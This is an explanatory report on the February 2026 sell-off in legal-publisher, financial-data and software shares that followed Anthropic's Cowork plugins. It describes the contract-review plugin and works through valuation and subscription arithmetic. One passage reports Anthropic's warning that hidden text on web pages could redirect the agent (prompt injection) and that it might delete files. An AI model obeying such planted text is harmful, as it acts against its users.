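# The February 2026 fall in legal, financial-data, consulting and Indian IT shares

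## What Anthropic released and how it could move other companies' shares

In early February 2026 investors sold shares in companies that charge for professional knowledge or skilled labour. Legal publishers, financial-data suppliers, consultancies and outsourcing firms fell first, and India's large IT services companies followed on 4 February. Press reports traced the selling to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. On 30 January it had published a set of add-ons, including one that could review contracts, for an office-work product less than three weeks old. Ford and Reinicke (2026), in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path*, said the legal tool set off the selling, though few people thought it was a game-changer on its own. Investors worried about what would come next. Anthropic's coding tools had helped transform software development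 over the previous year, and an analyst at the broker KeyBanc wrote that sales, marketing or finance might follow legal work.

### Claude Code, Cowork and plugins

An AI agent is an AI system that can use files and software to carry out tasks with many steps, as well as answer questions. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing and changing software. The programmer Simon Willison had long thought it was a general agent disguised as a developer tool, because almost anything people do on a computer can also be done by running code or typing commands. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, Willison (2026) wrote that it needed a better interface.

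Anthropic released Claude Cowork on 12 January 2026. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) explains that the company built it as a simpler version of Claude Code, on the same foundations, because developers had begun using Claude Code for work other than coding. The user gives Claude access to a folder and sets it a task, such as turning screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses or drafting a report from scattered notes. Claude makes a plan, works through it, reports its progress, and asks before taking any significant step. The company also warned that Claude might misread an instruction and delete files, and that attackers might hide text on a web page to change what Claude does (a "prompt injection").

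Few people could use Cowork at first because it ran only on Apple computers and was limited to subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month. Anthropic opened it to $20 subscribers on 16 January and to business plans on 23 January, but did not release the Windows version until 10 February, after the worst days of selling. In January, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026) described a possible threat to dozens of startups, which are much smaller companies than Thomson Reuters.

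Plugins widened the range of jobs Cowork could do. A plugin is a package of files that fits Cowork to one kind of work, and Anthropic's *Plugins overview* lists four possible components. Skills are written instructions, such as a company's rules on tone for customer letters, that Claude follows when a relevant task comes up. Connectors let Claude read and update outside systems, such as a database of sales contacts. Slash commands, which the user types, start a set procedure. Sub-agents work on parts of a job in parallel, so one can study competitors while another drafts the proposal.

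On 30 January, Anthropic released 11 plugins that its own staff had built and used, announcing them in the post *Customize Cowork with plugins*. Ten covered productivity, enterprise search, sales, finance, data, law, marketing, customer support, product management and biology research, and the eleventh was a tool for making more plugins. All were open source, so anyone could read, copy and change them. Every paying Claude user could install them.

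### One contract in the legal plugin

Suppose a supplier sends a company a draft contract for a software subscription. An in-house lawyer types /review-contract and attaches the file. Anthropic's *review-contract* instructs Claude to begin by asking which side the user is on, when the deal must close, whether the user has any particular concerns, and what the commercial background is.

It then looks for the company's playbook, a document in which the legal department sets out its preferred terms for each type of clause, the range staff may accept without asking anyone, and the points at which a senior or outside lawyer must step in. If there is no playbook, Claude offers to help write one, or else reviews the draft against general commercial standards and labels the result accordingly.

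Claude reads the whole contract before it flags anything, because clauses interact. For example, an unlimited promise to compensate the other side may do less damage if another clause caps total liability. The review covers at least 12 types of clause, including liability, intellectual property ownership, data protection, termination and payment. Claude marks each departure from the playbook with a colour.

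For example, if the playbook's standard is a cap on the supplier's liability of 12 months of fees, a draft with an 18-month cap is better than the standard for a customer, so it gets a green flag and needs no negotiation. A draft with a six-month cap gets a yellow flag. Claude then writes replacement wording (a redline), a fallback in case the supplier refuses, and an explanation of what accepting the clause unchanged would mean for the business. If the supplier will process personal data and the draft has no agreement on how, the flag is red, and Claude explains the risk, estimates the exposure and recommends whom to bring in.

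The lawyer gets a summary of the main problems and a plan for negotiating them. Claude sorts the points into those the company cannot concede, those it strongly prefers, and those it can trade away, such as an acceptable but not ideal choice of governing law. If the company has connected its contract-management system, Claude also suggests who should approve the deal.

Anthropic did not present the plugin as a replacement for a lawyer. The plugin's instructions rule out legal advice and require a reminder that qualified counsel should check the analysis before anyone relies on it. Anthropic's product page for the plugin, *Legal*, includes the sentence "All outputs should be reviewed by licensed attorneys."

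The procedure is a few pages of plain English, close to what a law department might give a new paralegal, and contains no court decisions. A good department could probably have written it unaided. A general model that could follow such a document was harder to value, because it could also follow one on tax or insurance claims. Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale* (2026), dated 12 May, announced 12 more legal plugins and over 20 connectors, including one to a Thomson Reuters product. It also reported that legal professionals had become more engaged with Cowork than users in any other field of office work.

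### The other February releases

Anthropic went on publishing through February. The share falls that followed are easiest to see for the releases of 20 and 23 February.

- 5 February: Claude Opus 4.6, an upgraded model. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* confirms the date. Anthropic promoted the model for financial analysis and for work on documents, spreadsheets and presentations, including inside Cowork. On GDPval-AA, a test built from paid work in finance, law and other fields, it scored about 144 Elo points above OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and a gap of that size means winning roughly 70% of direct comparisons.
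- 20 February: Claude Code Security, a tool that scans software for weaknesses and suggests repairs for a person to review, which the company introduced in Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026). JFrog, a company that helps businesses manage the software they build, lost nearly 25% that day, according to CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from a Washington research institute. On Monday 23 February CrowdStrike, Datadog and Zscaler fell around 11%.
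- 23 February: a post on COBOL, a decades-old programming language that still runs many bank, airline and government systems, mostly on IBM mainframes. In Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) the company argued that Claude Code could map and document such programs, the most expensive part of replacing them, and so cut the job to "quarters instead of years". The client's own engineers would still decide what to replace and whether the tests were good enough. IBM shares fell 13%, their largest one-day percentage loss since October 2000, as Vlastelica reported in *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization* (2026). The post described a use for an existing tool and launched no new product.
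- 24 February: plugins for whole companies and for finance. Anthropic's *Cowork and plugins for teams across the enterprise* (2026) let firms run private plugin collections for their staff and added plugins for human resources, design, engineering and operations. Anthropic's *Cowork and plugins for finance* (2026) added five more, for financial analysis, investment banking, equity research, private equity and wealth management.

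Several data companies contributed to the finance release, which makes it harder to see Anthropic only as their rival. FactSet and MSCI, which sell market and index data, supplied connectors, and LSEG (the London Stock Exchange Group) and S&P Global built their own plugins. LSEG's plugin works only for customers who already pay for its data. Anthropic wrote in its post about the release that no general-purpose plugin could replicate proprietary data of this kind.

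Software makers' shares were also falling. Singh and Ahmed reported for Reuters on 5 February that the S&P 500 software and services index had lost about $1 trillion in market value since 28 January, two days before the plugins came out. By the middle of the month, J.P. Morgan put the fall in software companies' market value at about $2 trillion, according to *Trillion-dollar AI market wipeout* (Pringle, 2026).

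### How a share can fall 15% while profit stays the same

Little of this showed in company accounts. Chessum (2026) observed in *Short Interest Increases as Software Stocks Reprice* that many leading software companies lost 20% to 40% of their share price within weeks, although most had reported revenue growth and earnings at or above analysts' expectations. Ford and Reinicke pointed out that Salesforce and ServiceNow, two of the largest, had not told investors that they were losing customers because of AI.

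There is no contradiction here, because a share is a claim on all the cash a company will ever produce, and this year's is a small part of that. Investors also count later cash for less, since they want a return for waiting and for the risk. If they require 8% a year, $108 due in a year is worth $100 today. Now let the cash grow at a steady rate for ever. Each year's cash, at today's value, is then a fixed fraction of the year before's, and the endless series adds up to a short formula:

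value = next year's cash / (required return − growth)

The formula holds only while growth is below the required return. With a required return of 8% and growth of 4%, the company is worth 1/0.04, or 25 times next year's cash. If investors come to expect growth of 3.3%, its value falls by 15%, to 1/0.047, or about 21 times next year's cash, even though that cash is unchanged. The figures for a company that will produce $100 million next year are as follows.

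| Expected growth | Value today | Change in value | Cash in year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $2,500 million | none | $142 million |
| 3.3% | $2,128 million | −15% | $134 million |
| 3% | $2,000 million | −20% | $130 million |
| 2% | $1,667 million | −33% | $120 million |

Evidence that the price drop was justified would arrive slowly. The price drops 15% in a day, but the last column shows that cash is only 6% lower after ten years. At 4% growth, about 69% of the value comes from cash more than ten years away.

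Companies do not grow at one rate forever, so analysts usually forecast some years in detail and use a formula like this for the rest. The resulting valuation is still sensitive to long-term growth. In April, Siddarth S reported for Reuters on a Goldman Sachs estimate that profits more than ten years ahead made up about 75% of the equity value of the S&P 500, near a 25-year high. Goldman estimated that cutting long-term growth by one percentage point would take about 15% off the combined enterprise value of those companies (roughly, the value of their shares plus their net debt). The loss would be about 29% for fast-growing companies and about 10% for slow-growing ones. The formula gives the same pattern because fast-growing companies have a smaller gap between required return and growth, so a one-point cut in growth widens that gap by a larger proportion. Only 5% of S&P 500 companies had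 discussed financial measures more than five years out in their recent earnings calls, so investors had little from management to compare with a more pessimistic forecast.

In Goldman Sachs' *Which Software Companies Will Benefit from AI?* (2026), software analyst Matthew Martino explained the fear that AI agents would lower software companies' growth. If workers give their instructions to an agent, and the agent fetches what it needs from older programs, those programs become little more than data stores. Their owners then cannot charge as much, especially if they charge per user. Companies that bill by the hour for skilled work face a related problem if agents reduce the hours a job takes. Goldman's strategists calculated that software share prices at their recent peak had implied medium-term revenue growth of 15% to 20% a year, and that after the fall they implied 5% to 10%. These rates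 describe only a few years ahead, so they do not belong in the formula for endless growth. Martino thought investors had marked down strong and weak companies alike, and that the fall reflected a change of mood more than a decline in the businesses.

He also thought that the uncertainty justified a higher risk premium, the extra return investors ask for bearing risk. If growth stays at 4% and the required return rises from 8% to 8.7%, the gap between them is again 4.7 points and the loss is again 15%. Nobody can therefore tell from a share price alone whether investors expect AI to take a company's customers or have only become less sure that it won't.

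The price-earnings multiple, a company's share price divided by its yearly earnings per share, helps in comparing the fear with later results. A share that costs $100 and earns $4 has a multiple of 25. If the price drops to $85 on the same earnings, the multiple falls to about 21. A falling multiple on steady earnings usually means investors have changed their view of the company's future rather than its present.

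The other measure is organic growth, which is revenue growth without the effects of acquisitions, disposals and exchange rates. RELX, which owns the legal database LexisNexis, reports a similar figure as underlying growth. If a company's revenue rises 10%, but four points of that came from a business it bought and one from a weaker home currency, its organic growth is about 5%. Organic growth is the published figure closest to the growth rate in the formula. It is still an imprecise test, since a fall from 4% to 3.3% could easily result from an ordinary bad year. Ben Snider, Goldman's chief US equity strategist, told Singh and Ahmed that near-term earnings would be important signs of resilience but in many cases could not disprove the long-term risk.

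## Legal publishers: Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer

Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer sell lawyers searchable databases of law and software for legal work. Anthropic's legal plugin competed with the software but contained no case law. Shares in all three companies still fell by more than 10% on 3 February 2026.

### Databases of law and workflow software

A lawyer advising on a disputed dismissal needs the statute, the court decisions applying it, and some assurance that no later court has overruled them. Thomson Reuters sells access to this material through Westlaw, and RELX does so through LexisNexis. Judgments and statutes are public documents, so customers mostly pay for the work of collecting, linking, updating and explaining them. David Wong, who is chief product officer of Thomson Reuters and therefore an interested party, writes in *Legal AI is splitting in two*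 (2026) that Westlaw holds millions of court decisions, statutes and regulations. A sister product, Practical Law, supplies thousands of practice notes and documents drafted by lawyers.

Wolters Kluwer also sells legal texts and commentary, but it earns most of its money from products for health workers, accountants and compliance departments. Although RELX is well known among lawyers, legal is only the third largest of its four divisions, according to Evans (2026) in *AI software sell-off*. Risk analytics, which includes fraud and identity checks, and the scientific publisher Elsevier are both larger, and trade exhibitions are smaller.

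Workflow software handles tasks related to legal work, such as comparing a contract with a company's own rules, sorting nondisclosure agreements or drafting routine replies. Much of this requires the customer's documents but not a law library. Thomson Reuters' AI assistant, CoCounsel, can both search the Westlaw database and review contracts. Marchese (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*, judged that the plugin threatened the company's workflow products more than its database. Those products had become a major focus for growth, and the company expected to spend more than $200 million a year on generative AI in 2025 and 2026.

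### The falls of 3 February

Anthropic released the plugin on a Friday, and the heavy selling came the following Tuesday. Thomson Reuters fell 16% that day, RELX 14% and Wolters Kluwer 13%, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed*. It was RELX's worst day since 1988. Some larger figures for Thomson Reuters date from before the market closed. *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026), from Reuters, the news agency Thomson Reuters owns, reported a fall of nearly 18%, and ComplexDiscovery's *Market Reaction or Overreaction?* gave 18% as the low point. LegalZoom, which sells legal documents and services online to consumers and small businesses, fell 19.7%.

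These shares had been falling for months. Reuters reported that RELX had almost halved from its peak in February 2025. That figure includes the 14% fall, so the shares must have been about 40% below the peak the day before. Thomson Reuters had dropped about 22% in 2025 and a further 18% or so in January 2026, which left it about 36% below its price at the start of 2025. Wolters Kluwer had also peaked before July 2025, according to the legal market analyst Raymond Blyd, cited in Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. Investors had worried since the summer about young companies such as Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms. The plugin was the first direct move into legal software by a major developer of language models.

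The size of the falls did not match the companies' dependence on legal customers. Morningstar estimated that legal work brought in 45% of Thomson Reuters' operating profit but only 10% to 13% at each of RELX and Wolters Kluwer. If the plugin had made RELX's whole legal division worthless, and investors valued a pound of profit equally in every division, the shares should have fallen 10% to 13%, less than they did. Investors must therefore have marked down businesses that the plugin did not touch, such as scientific journals, or asked for a higher return on the whole company. Thomson Reuters' 16% fall was equivalent to losing a little over a third of its legal business.

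LegalZoom's fall also suggests that investors were selling across the sector. Artificial Lawyer's *Claude Crash Impact on Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis is Irrational* made this argument, pointing out that LegalZoom is a very different company from the three publishers. Morningstar, itself a financial-data company whose shares lost 9% that day, kept its estimates of the publishers' value. Its analysts were surprised that the shares fell so far, since investors had already stopped paying extra for the gains AI might bring.

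Two days later, Thomson Reuters published its results for the last quarter of 2025. Revenue rose 5%, more than analysts expected, but net earnings fell 43% and missed forecasts. The shares fell again, by almost 6% (Balakrishnan, 2026, *Thomson Reuters shares plunge as it defends AI strategy*), leaving them almost 22% below their price five days earlier.

### How an AI company could take the publishers' growth

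Companies that sell legal AI software usually license a language model from a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI, add instructions and an interface, and sell the result for particular legal tasks. Their business depends on the developer staying out of that market. With the plugin, Anthropic offered all of this itself. Bob Ambrogi, a legal technology writer quoted by Goodman, saw this as bypassing the vendor to reach the customer directly. A company's legal department can also adapt the plugin without waiting for a supplier to add a feature.

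Michael Kennedy, who runs legal technology research at the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, called the share selling a bet against the publishers' growth more than against their survival. He told Goodman that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis would not disappear because of a plugin. But he thought the plugin had made it "really obvious" that legal AI tools were easier to build than their sellers needed them to be. If many small suppliers and in-house teams can build them, an established publisher will find it harder to win a large share of the new market.

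Workflow software can account for a much larger share of a company's growth than of its revenue. In its results for 2025, Wolters Kluwer (2026) reported that cloud software made up 21% of revenue and grew 15%, while the whole company grew 6% organically. Cloud software had been about 19% of the previous year's revenue, so its growth added almost three percentage points to the total, or nearly half. Much of this software is for accountants and compliance staff, and the legal plugin did not affect it directly. But an investor who thought the databases were safe could still have wanted to sell because of the risk to growth from workflow software.

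A second worry was that customers would need fewer licences. Suppose a law firm pays $5,000 a year for each of 100 users, or $500,000 in all. If AI allows 80 lawyers to do the same work, the firm can cut its bill to $400,000. To keep its revenue, the publisher would have to raise the price to $6,250 a user or find another way to charge. Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the fund manager Schroders, told Reuters that AI threatened per-user pricing in this way. He also thought investors had paid a premium for these companies because their sales were predictable, and that the speed of AI development was reducing that premium.

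Morgan Stanley analysts found the investors they spoke to "overwhelmingly bearish" on Thomson Reuters. Most doubted that its legal segment could keep growing at the same rate in competition with specialised AI tools. Private investors were funding those tools. Goodman reported that Harvey was in talks to raise $200 million at a valuation of $11 billion, and that its European rival Legora was seeking $400 million. But both companies also rely on outside language models, including Anthropic's Claude, so a plugin from Anthropic was awkward for them too.

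### What the plugin lacked

Artificial Lawyer, whose writer owned no shares in the companies, defended the publishers as "legal data fortresses" because nobody could easily copy the databases they had spent decades building. The plugin, by contrast, mostly did basic contract review, and a law firm would need a business licence and some technical help to use it safely. The products most at risk were simple tools that added little to a general language model, and most of their makers are not listed on a stock exchange. Investors who wanted to bet against legal software therefore had few obvious shares to sell, which may be one reason the large publishers' shares fell.

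Steve Hasker, the chief executive of Thomson Reuters and so an interested party, made the same case on the February results call. He told analysts that no important new AI model was entering legal research, and that his company employed attorneys to fetch records directly from courthouses. Wong later distinguished legal tasks that require authoritative sources, such as researching an unsettled question or checking an agreement against current regulations, from those that do not, such as comparing a contract with an internal playbook. He described a test in which a company's top lawyer asked Claude to review a contract and it drew on Wikipedia. Wong attributed this to the lack of a legal database for Claude to search, and thought more capable models alone would not fix the problem.

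Citations matter because lawyers are responsible for mistakes in AI-drafted work and so have to check it. ComplexDiscovery called the time this takes a "verification tax". Suppose research on a point takes an hour by hand, and an AI produces a draft in a minute. Checking the draft might take 40 minutes if the lawyer has to look up every case somewhere else, but 15 if each citation opens the judgment at the right passage and the system flags later decisions that overrule it. A publisher can charge for the time saved and for reducing the chance of a false citation, which may cost a law firm much more than the subscription.

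However, Wong acknowledged that Anthropic's plugin handled work without authoritative sources "extremely well", and he named Harvey and Legora as the companies it threatened. Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel also reviews contracts. If customers come to expect contract review from a general AI subscription, Thomson Reuters loses a way to grow, even if it keeps all its Westlaw customers.

An AI developer could also weaken Thomson Reuters's position without copying Westlaw. Lawyers could work in Claude and reach the publisher's database through a connector, like the one Anthropic added for a Thomson Reuters product in May. The publisher would still earn money from the data but might find it harder to sell anything else. ComplexDiscovery described this as a fear that the "intelligence layer" will become worth more than the "repository layer". Deutsche Bank, in a note that Evans reported on 4 February,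 expected the opposite for RELX, arguing that new AI interfaces would need better data and so raise the value of companies that owned it. Both views assume that the database survives, but they disagree about whether its owner or the interface's owner will have more power over the price.

### CoCounsel, Thomson LLM and the February partnerships

By 24 February the publishers were publicly doing business with Anthropic. Hasker appeared on a customer panel at an Anthropic event. Anthropic released a video on how Thomson Reuters had used Anthropic's agent-building software to redesign CoCounsel Legal, and LexisNexis added the legal plugin to its AI product, Protégé. Thomson Reuters shares rose 11% and RELX 5.5%. LegalZoom, one of the services Anthropic planned to connect to Cowork, gained more than 2%.

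Goodman credited the rebound to the partnerships. Wong credited his company's announcement, made at almost the same time, that CoCounsel had reached one million users in 107 countries and territories. He called the 11% rise the company's largest one-day gain since 2009. Investors had both pieces of news, so the price movement does not show which explanation is correct. The number of users is weak evidence of revenue, since it does not show how often people used CoCounsel or what they paid for it.

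Cooperating with AI companies makes Thomson Reuters dependent on potential competitors for a central part of its product. CoCounsel runs on a mix of language models, including custom ones from OpenAI and other suppliers, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Anthropic legal tool jolts share price of global legal data leaders*. Thomson Reuters has also developed its own model, Thomson LLM. In the company's statement of 3 November, Hasker was optimistic about the model's potential but said the company was still discussing commercial opportunities with customers. A successful model might make the company less dependent on its suppliers and give it something new to sell, but talks with customers are weaker evidence than sales. Hasker also called customers' use of the new CoCounsel Legal "very encouraging". The company had just released a similar product for tax, audit and accounting.

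On 3 December, Wolters Kluwer (2026) announced that its legal AI product, Libra, would expand to France and Spain and exchange data with Kleos, the company's case-management software for law firms.

### Results up to November 2026

None of the three companies reported the slowdown that investors had feared.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Organic growth, whole company | Organic growth, legal business |
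|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | July to September | 10% | 9% |
| RELX | January to September | 7% | 10% |
| Wolters Kluwer | January to September | 6% | expected to exceed 5% for the year |

The Thomson Reuters figures are the most direct evidence against the bear case, because the company depends most on legal customers. Its legal revenue for the quarter was $788 million, up from $721 million a year earlier. Recurring revenue, most of it from subscriptions, made up 88% of the company's total and grew 8% organically. One-off transactions grew 23% and raised total growth to 10%, so the 8% is the better measure of subscriber spending. APA's *Thomson Reuters steigert Umsatz und hebt Jahresziele an* (2026) reported that revenue at Reuters, the news business, rose 12%, partly because AI developers paid for licences to train models on its news.

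Profit fell to $339 million from $423 million a year earlier, according to The Canadian Press' *Thomson Reuters reports Q3 profit down from year ago* (2026). The main reason was that the 2025 quarter included a gain from selling the company's remaining stake in a business called Elite, which had nothing to do with customers leaving. Higher amortisation of software, the accounting charge that spreads the cost of building a product over several years, had a smaller effect. Adjusted earnings, which leave out items such as the Elite gain, rose from $0.71 to $0.81 a share but missed analysts' forecasts, according to Baystreet.ca's *Thomson Reuters’ Financial Results Miss Wall Street Targets*. Free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell 23% because of higher taxes, more investment and the timing of payments. Keeping customers may cost more than it used to, even when revenue keeps growing.

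The sale of most of its print business makes Thomson Reuters's results look a little better than the underlying business. On 1 October it sold 51% of print for about $500 million to investors advised by the private-equity firm KKR, and it now leaves print out of its reported revenue and forecasts. APA presented the new forecast for the year, 8.5% to 9% against about 8% before, as an increase. The company attributed the update to the removal of print and left its forecast for the three main segments (legal, corporate, and tax and accounting) unchanged. Much or all of the apparent improvement therefore came from dropping a weaker business.

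The other transaction was a $600 million share buyback, announced in February and completed by November. A buyback divides profit among fewer shares, so if profit is flat and the number of shares falls 2%, earnings per share rise about 2%. Adjusted earnings per share rose 14% in the quarter, while adjusted profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation rose only 10%, and the company listed the smaller number of shares among the reasons. Organic revenue growth is the safer measure because a buyback does not affect it.

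*Relx defies AI disruption fears as growth holds firm* (Koopman, 2026) linked the 10% growth in RELX's legal sales to law firms' greater use of AI research tools. So far, that is the opposite of what the bears predicted. Risk analytics grew 8% and scientific publishing 6%. RELX argues that its specialist data lets it build products that customers will pay more for. Koopman thought the figures pointed to strong demand but that the longer-term threat from AI rivals had "yet to be tested".

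Wolters Kluwer's growth hardly changed, at 6% in the first nine months of both 2025 (Wolters Kluwer, 2025) and 2026 (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). First-quarter growth in 2026 was weaker, at 5% (Wolters Kluwer, 2026), and the shares came under pressure the day it was reported. Falling print sales explain the dip, as they took 1.3 points off growth that quarter, compared with half a point in 2025. Without print, the company would have grown about 6.3% in the quarter, against about 6.5% in 2025. Recurring revenue grew 7% in both periods, and cloud software growth slowed only from 15% to 14%.

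### Why subscriptions delay the evidence

A law firm that signs a three-year contract in January 2026 and finds a cheaper tool in March will usually keep paying until the end of 2028. A publisher's revenue can therefore look healthy long after its customers have decided to spend less. Suppose all of a publisher's contracts last three years, their renewal dates are spread evenly, and revenue would normally grow 7% a year, but from now on every customer spends 15% less when it renews.

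| Year | Revenue lost to smaller renewals | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 15% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 15% | 7% |

Only a third of customers renew in the first year, on average halfway through it, so the publisher loses half of a third of 15%, or 2.5% of its revenue. Growth is weakest in the second and third years. If customers renew their old contracts while they spend the first year testing AI tools, the first small drop comes a year later.

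Legal revenue growth of 9% or 10% in the 2026 results makes it unlikely that lawyers began to abandon Westlaw or LexisNexis in large numbers in February, because some of that loss should have appeared by September. A slower loss is still possible, and a publisher could also be charging more for AI features while its customers buy fewer licences. If a firm cuts its licences by 10% and pays 20% more for each one that remains, its bill rises 8% and the publisher reports growth. Whether that growth can last depends on how much further prices can rise before another supplier looks cheap.

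Renewal rates and the number of paying users would show such a change earlier than total revenue. One-off sales can also change sooner, because customers decide on each purchase separately. Among these sales, transactions at Thomson Reuters grew 23% in the third quarter, while non-recurring revenue at Wolters Kluwer fell 5% in the first quarter. Both figures include non-legal products.

### Share prices after February

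By the autumn, Thomson Reuters and RELX had recovered what they lost on 3 February, but Wolters Kluwer was still well below its price a year earlier.

| Company | Earlier price | Price during the fall | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | about $109, 2 February | $90, during trading on 3 February | $118, about 6 November |
| RELX | at least 2,500p, 2 February | 2,153p, 4 February | about 2,900p to 3,240p, about 25 October |
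| Wolters Kluwer | €110, 5 November 2025 | €56, lowest of the year | €91, about 5 November |

The prices for 2 February are calculated from the later price and the reported percentage fall. The autumn prices are only a rough guide because they come from InTickers, a stock-tip website. Its *Thomson Reuters Corporation (TRI) Stock Analysis* gives the Thomson Reuters price, and its *RELX PLC (RELX) Stock Analysis* gives $40.54 for RELX's American shares. The range in pence assumes a pound cost between $1.25 and $1.40. Even the bottom of that range is above RELX's price before the February fall, but the shares had almost halved from their 2025 peak by early February, so the autumn price was probably still about a quarter below that peak.

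Wolters Kluwer's shares fell for longer. They traded at €110.15 in November 2025, according to RTTNews' *Wolters Kluwer 9M Adj. Profit, Revenue Rise, Backs FY View*. In May 2026, BÖRSE ONLINE's *Wolters Kluwer Aktie* carried a headline about AI worries still weighing on the shares. On 5 August they were down on the day at €70.70, despite higher reported profit, according to Zonebourse's *Wolters Kluwer en retrait malgré des bénéfices en amélioration*. Analist.nl's *Aandeel Wolters Kluwer* gives a November price of €91.16 and a low of €55.82, which is about half the €110.15 price. Organic growth stayed at 5% or 6% throughout, so almost all of the fall came from investors' lower expectations for the company's future.

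By November, analysts had begun to raise their price targets (their estimates of what a share should fetch) for Wolters Kluwer. Barclays raised its target from €90 to €105 after the nine-month results, according to dpa-AFX's *BARCLAYS stuft Wolters Kluwer auf 'Overweight'* (2026). Morningstar's *RELX PLC ADR Analysis* headlined a note of 22 October "Shares Deeply Undervalued". Deutsche Bank, which had called RELX "a mispriced AI beneficiary" in February, also still recommended the shares. Its target had been 3,700p the day after the February fall but was now 3,100p, according to dpa-AFX's *DEUTSCHE BANK RESEARCH stuft Relx auf 'Buy'* (2026).

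## Financial and credit data: LSEG, FactSet, S&P Global and Experian

On 3 February investors also sold LSEG, FactSet, S&P Global and the credit bureau Experian, which all sell mainly to banks, fund managers and lenders. Osipovich and Dummett remarked in *AI Threatens a Wall Street Cash Cow* that a legal plugin seemed to have little to do with financial data. The four companies earn their money in different ways, but like the legal publishers, they had all done well by gathering huge amounts of information and selling it at a high price.

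### Feeds, workstations, ratings and credit files

LSEG still runs the London Stock Exchange, but it has spent years becoming a data seller. Its market-data feeds send prices and company figures straight into banks' computer systems. Exchanges own the prices of the trades they host, and a data vendor needs a licence to pass them on. A bank that wants live prices therefore has to pay for them, however good its AI model is. The fee for a feed depends mostly on which data the bank takes and how widely it uses them. LSEG also sells a workstation for analysts and traders, so part of its revenue depends on the number of human users.

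FactSet is best known for its workstation, a program in which an analyst looks up a company's accounts, builds a valuation or measures a fund's performance. On a results call in March, transcribed in StatementDog's *FactSet Research Systems Inc. (FDS) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, its chief executive, Sanoke Viswanathan, said the sources of its data include more than 300 stock exchanges, millions of company websites and thousands of data partners. Some of the raw material is public and some belongs to other companies. FactSet charges for cleaning and linking it, and for the right to use it. No law requires a bank to buy this from FactSet. Vendors have traditionally charged for workstations per user.

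A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. S&P Global and Moody's own their ratings, and the borrower usually pays for one when it sells bonds, so ratings revenue depends on how many bonds companies sell. Many funds' investment rules, and some rules on bank capital, refer to ratings from recognised agencies, so a company could not simply replace an agency's rating with one from Claude. S&P Global also owns stock indices, including the S&P 500. Funds that track an index need a licence from its owner, and many pay a fee that rises with the money they manage.

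Lenders report their customers' loans and missed payments to Experian, which combines the records and sells credit reports back to lenders. The records are private, and the law limits who may see them, so an AI agent cannot collect them from the web. British lenders must assess whether a borrower can afford a loan, but no rule requires them to use Experian. Their fees depend largely on how many checks they run, which depends on how many people apply for credit.

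Per-user pricing made FactSet the most exposed of the four. Ratings and credit files were better protected, because capability alone does not enable an AI model to supply a recognised rating or a private credit record.

### The February falls

LSEG closed 13% lower on 3 February and Experian 8.3% lower, according to MoneyAM's *Late market roundup*. Smaller figures for LSEG probably date from earlier in the day. Sharecast News (2026) reported a 7.3% fall at 12:30, and Alpha Spread's *RELX, LSEG, and Experian Shares Drop After Anthropic Launches New AI Tool* (2026) reported falls of 8.1% for LSEG and 7.4% for Experian. LSEG had bought back shares on 2 February at an average of 8,221p, according to its *Transaction in Own Shares* (2026). A 13% fall from that average would leave the price near 7,150p.

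Reuters reported that FactSet fell 10.5% on the same day. LSEG, which has trading and clearing businesses and licenses its price data, fell further than FactSet, and Experian fell almost as far. Investors do not seem to have paid much attention to how each company charges.

Investors distinguished more between these companies on 5 February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and promoted it for financial analysis. FactSet dropped 10%, according to Fortune (2026). Wolf (2026), in *Anthropic's New Model Can Run Financial Analyses. Financial Data Stocks Tumble*, reported that S&P Global was down 4.2%, Nasdaq 3.7% and Moody's 3.3% during trading that day. This time FactSet, the company with the workstation, fell furthest, and the two rating agencies, S&P Global and Moody's, fell less than half as far. FactSet's falls on 3 and 5 February totalled about 19%. Raitano (2026), in *European data,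 analytics stocks fall after week of heavy selling*, reported that LSEG lost another 4.5% in early trading on 6 February, and Experian 1.7%.

S&P Global's shares had their worst recorded day of the episode on 10 February, closing 9.7% lower. Biswas and Kalita (2026) reported in *S&P Global shares fall on weak 2026 forecast, AI concerns* that the company had forecast lower 2026 profit than analysts expected and that its shares had reached their lowest price in more than two years. The Daily Upside noted that Moody's also fell 6.8%, although S&P's ratings revenue had just grown 8%. JPMorgan analysts called the selling an overreaction. Some of it was surely a response to the company's own forecast, since S&P expected revenue growth of 6.6% to 8.6%, down from 9% in 2025.

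### When a bank cuts 200 licences

Suppose a bank has 1,000 analysts, each with a workstation licence at an illustrative price of $12,000 a year. The data vendor receives $12 million a year. If AI lets the bank manage with 800 analysts, licence revenue falls to $9.6 million. To keep its revenue level, the vendor must collect $2.4 million a year for AI agents' access, equal to 25% of what the bank still pays for analysts' licences.

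| Licences left | Licence revenue | Agent fee needed | Agent fee per remaining analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | $10.8 million | $1.2 million | $1,333 |
| 800 | $9.6 million | $2.4 million | $3,000 |
| 500 | $6 million | $6 million | $12,000 |

The required fee per remaining analyst rises faster than the number of lost licences, because the lost revenue is spread over fewer analysts. Level revenue would also disappoint investors who had paid for growth. A vendor that normally grows 7% a year would need $12.84 million from this bank. With 800 licences at the old price, $3.24 million of that would have to come from agents.

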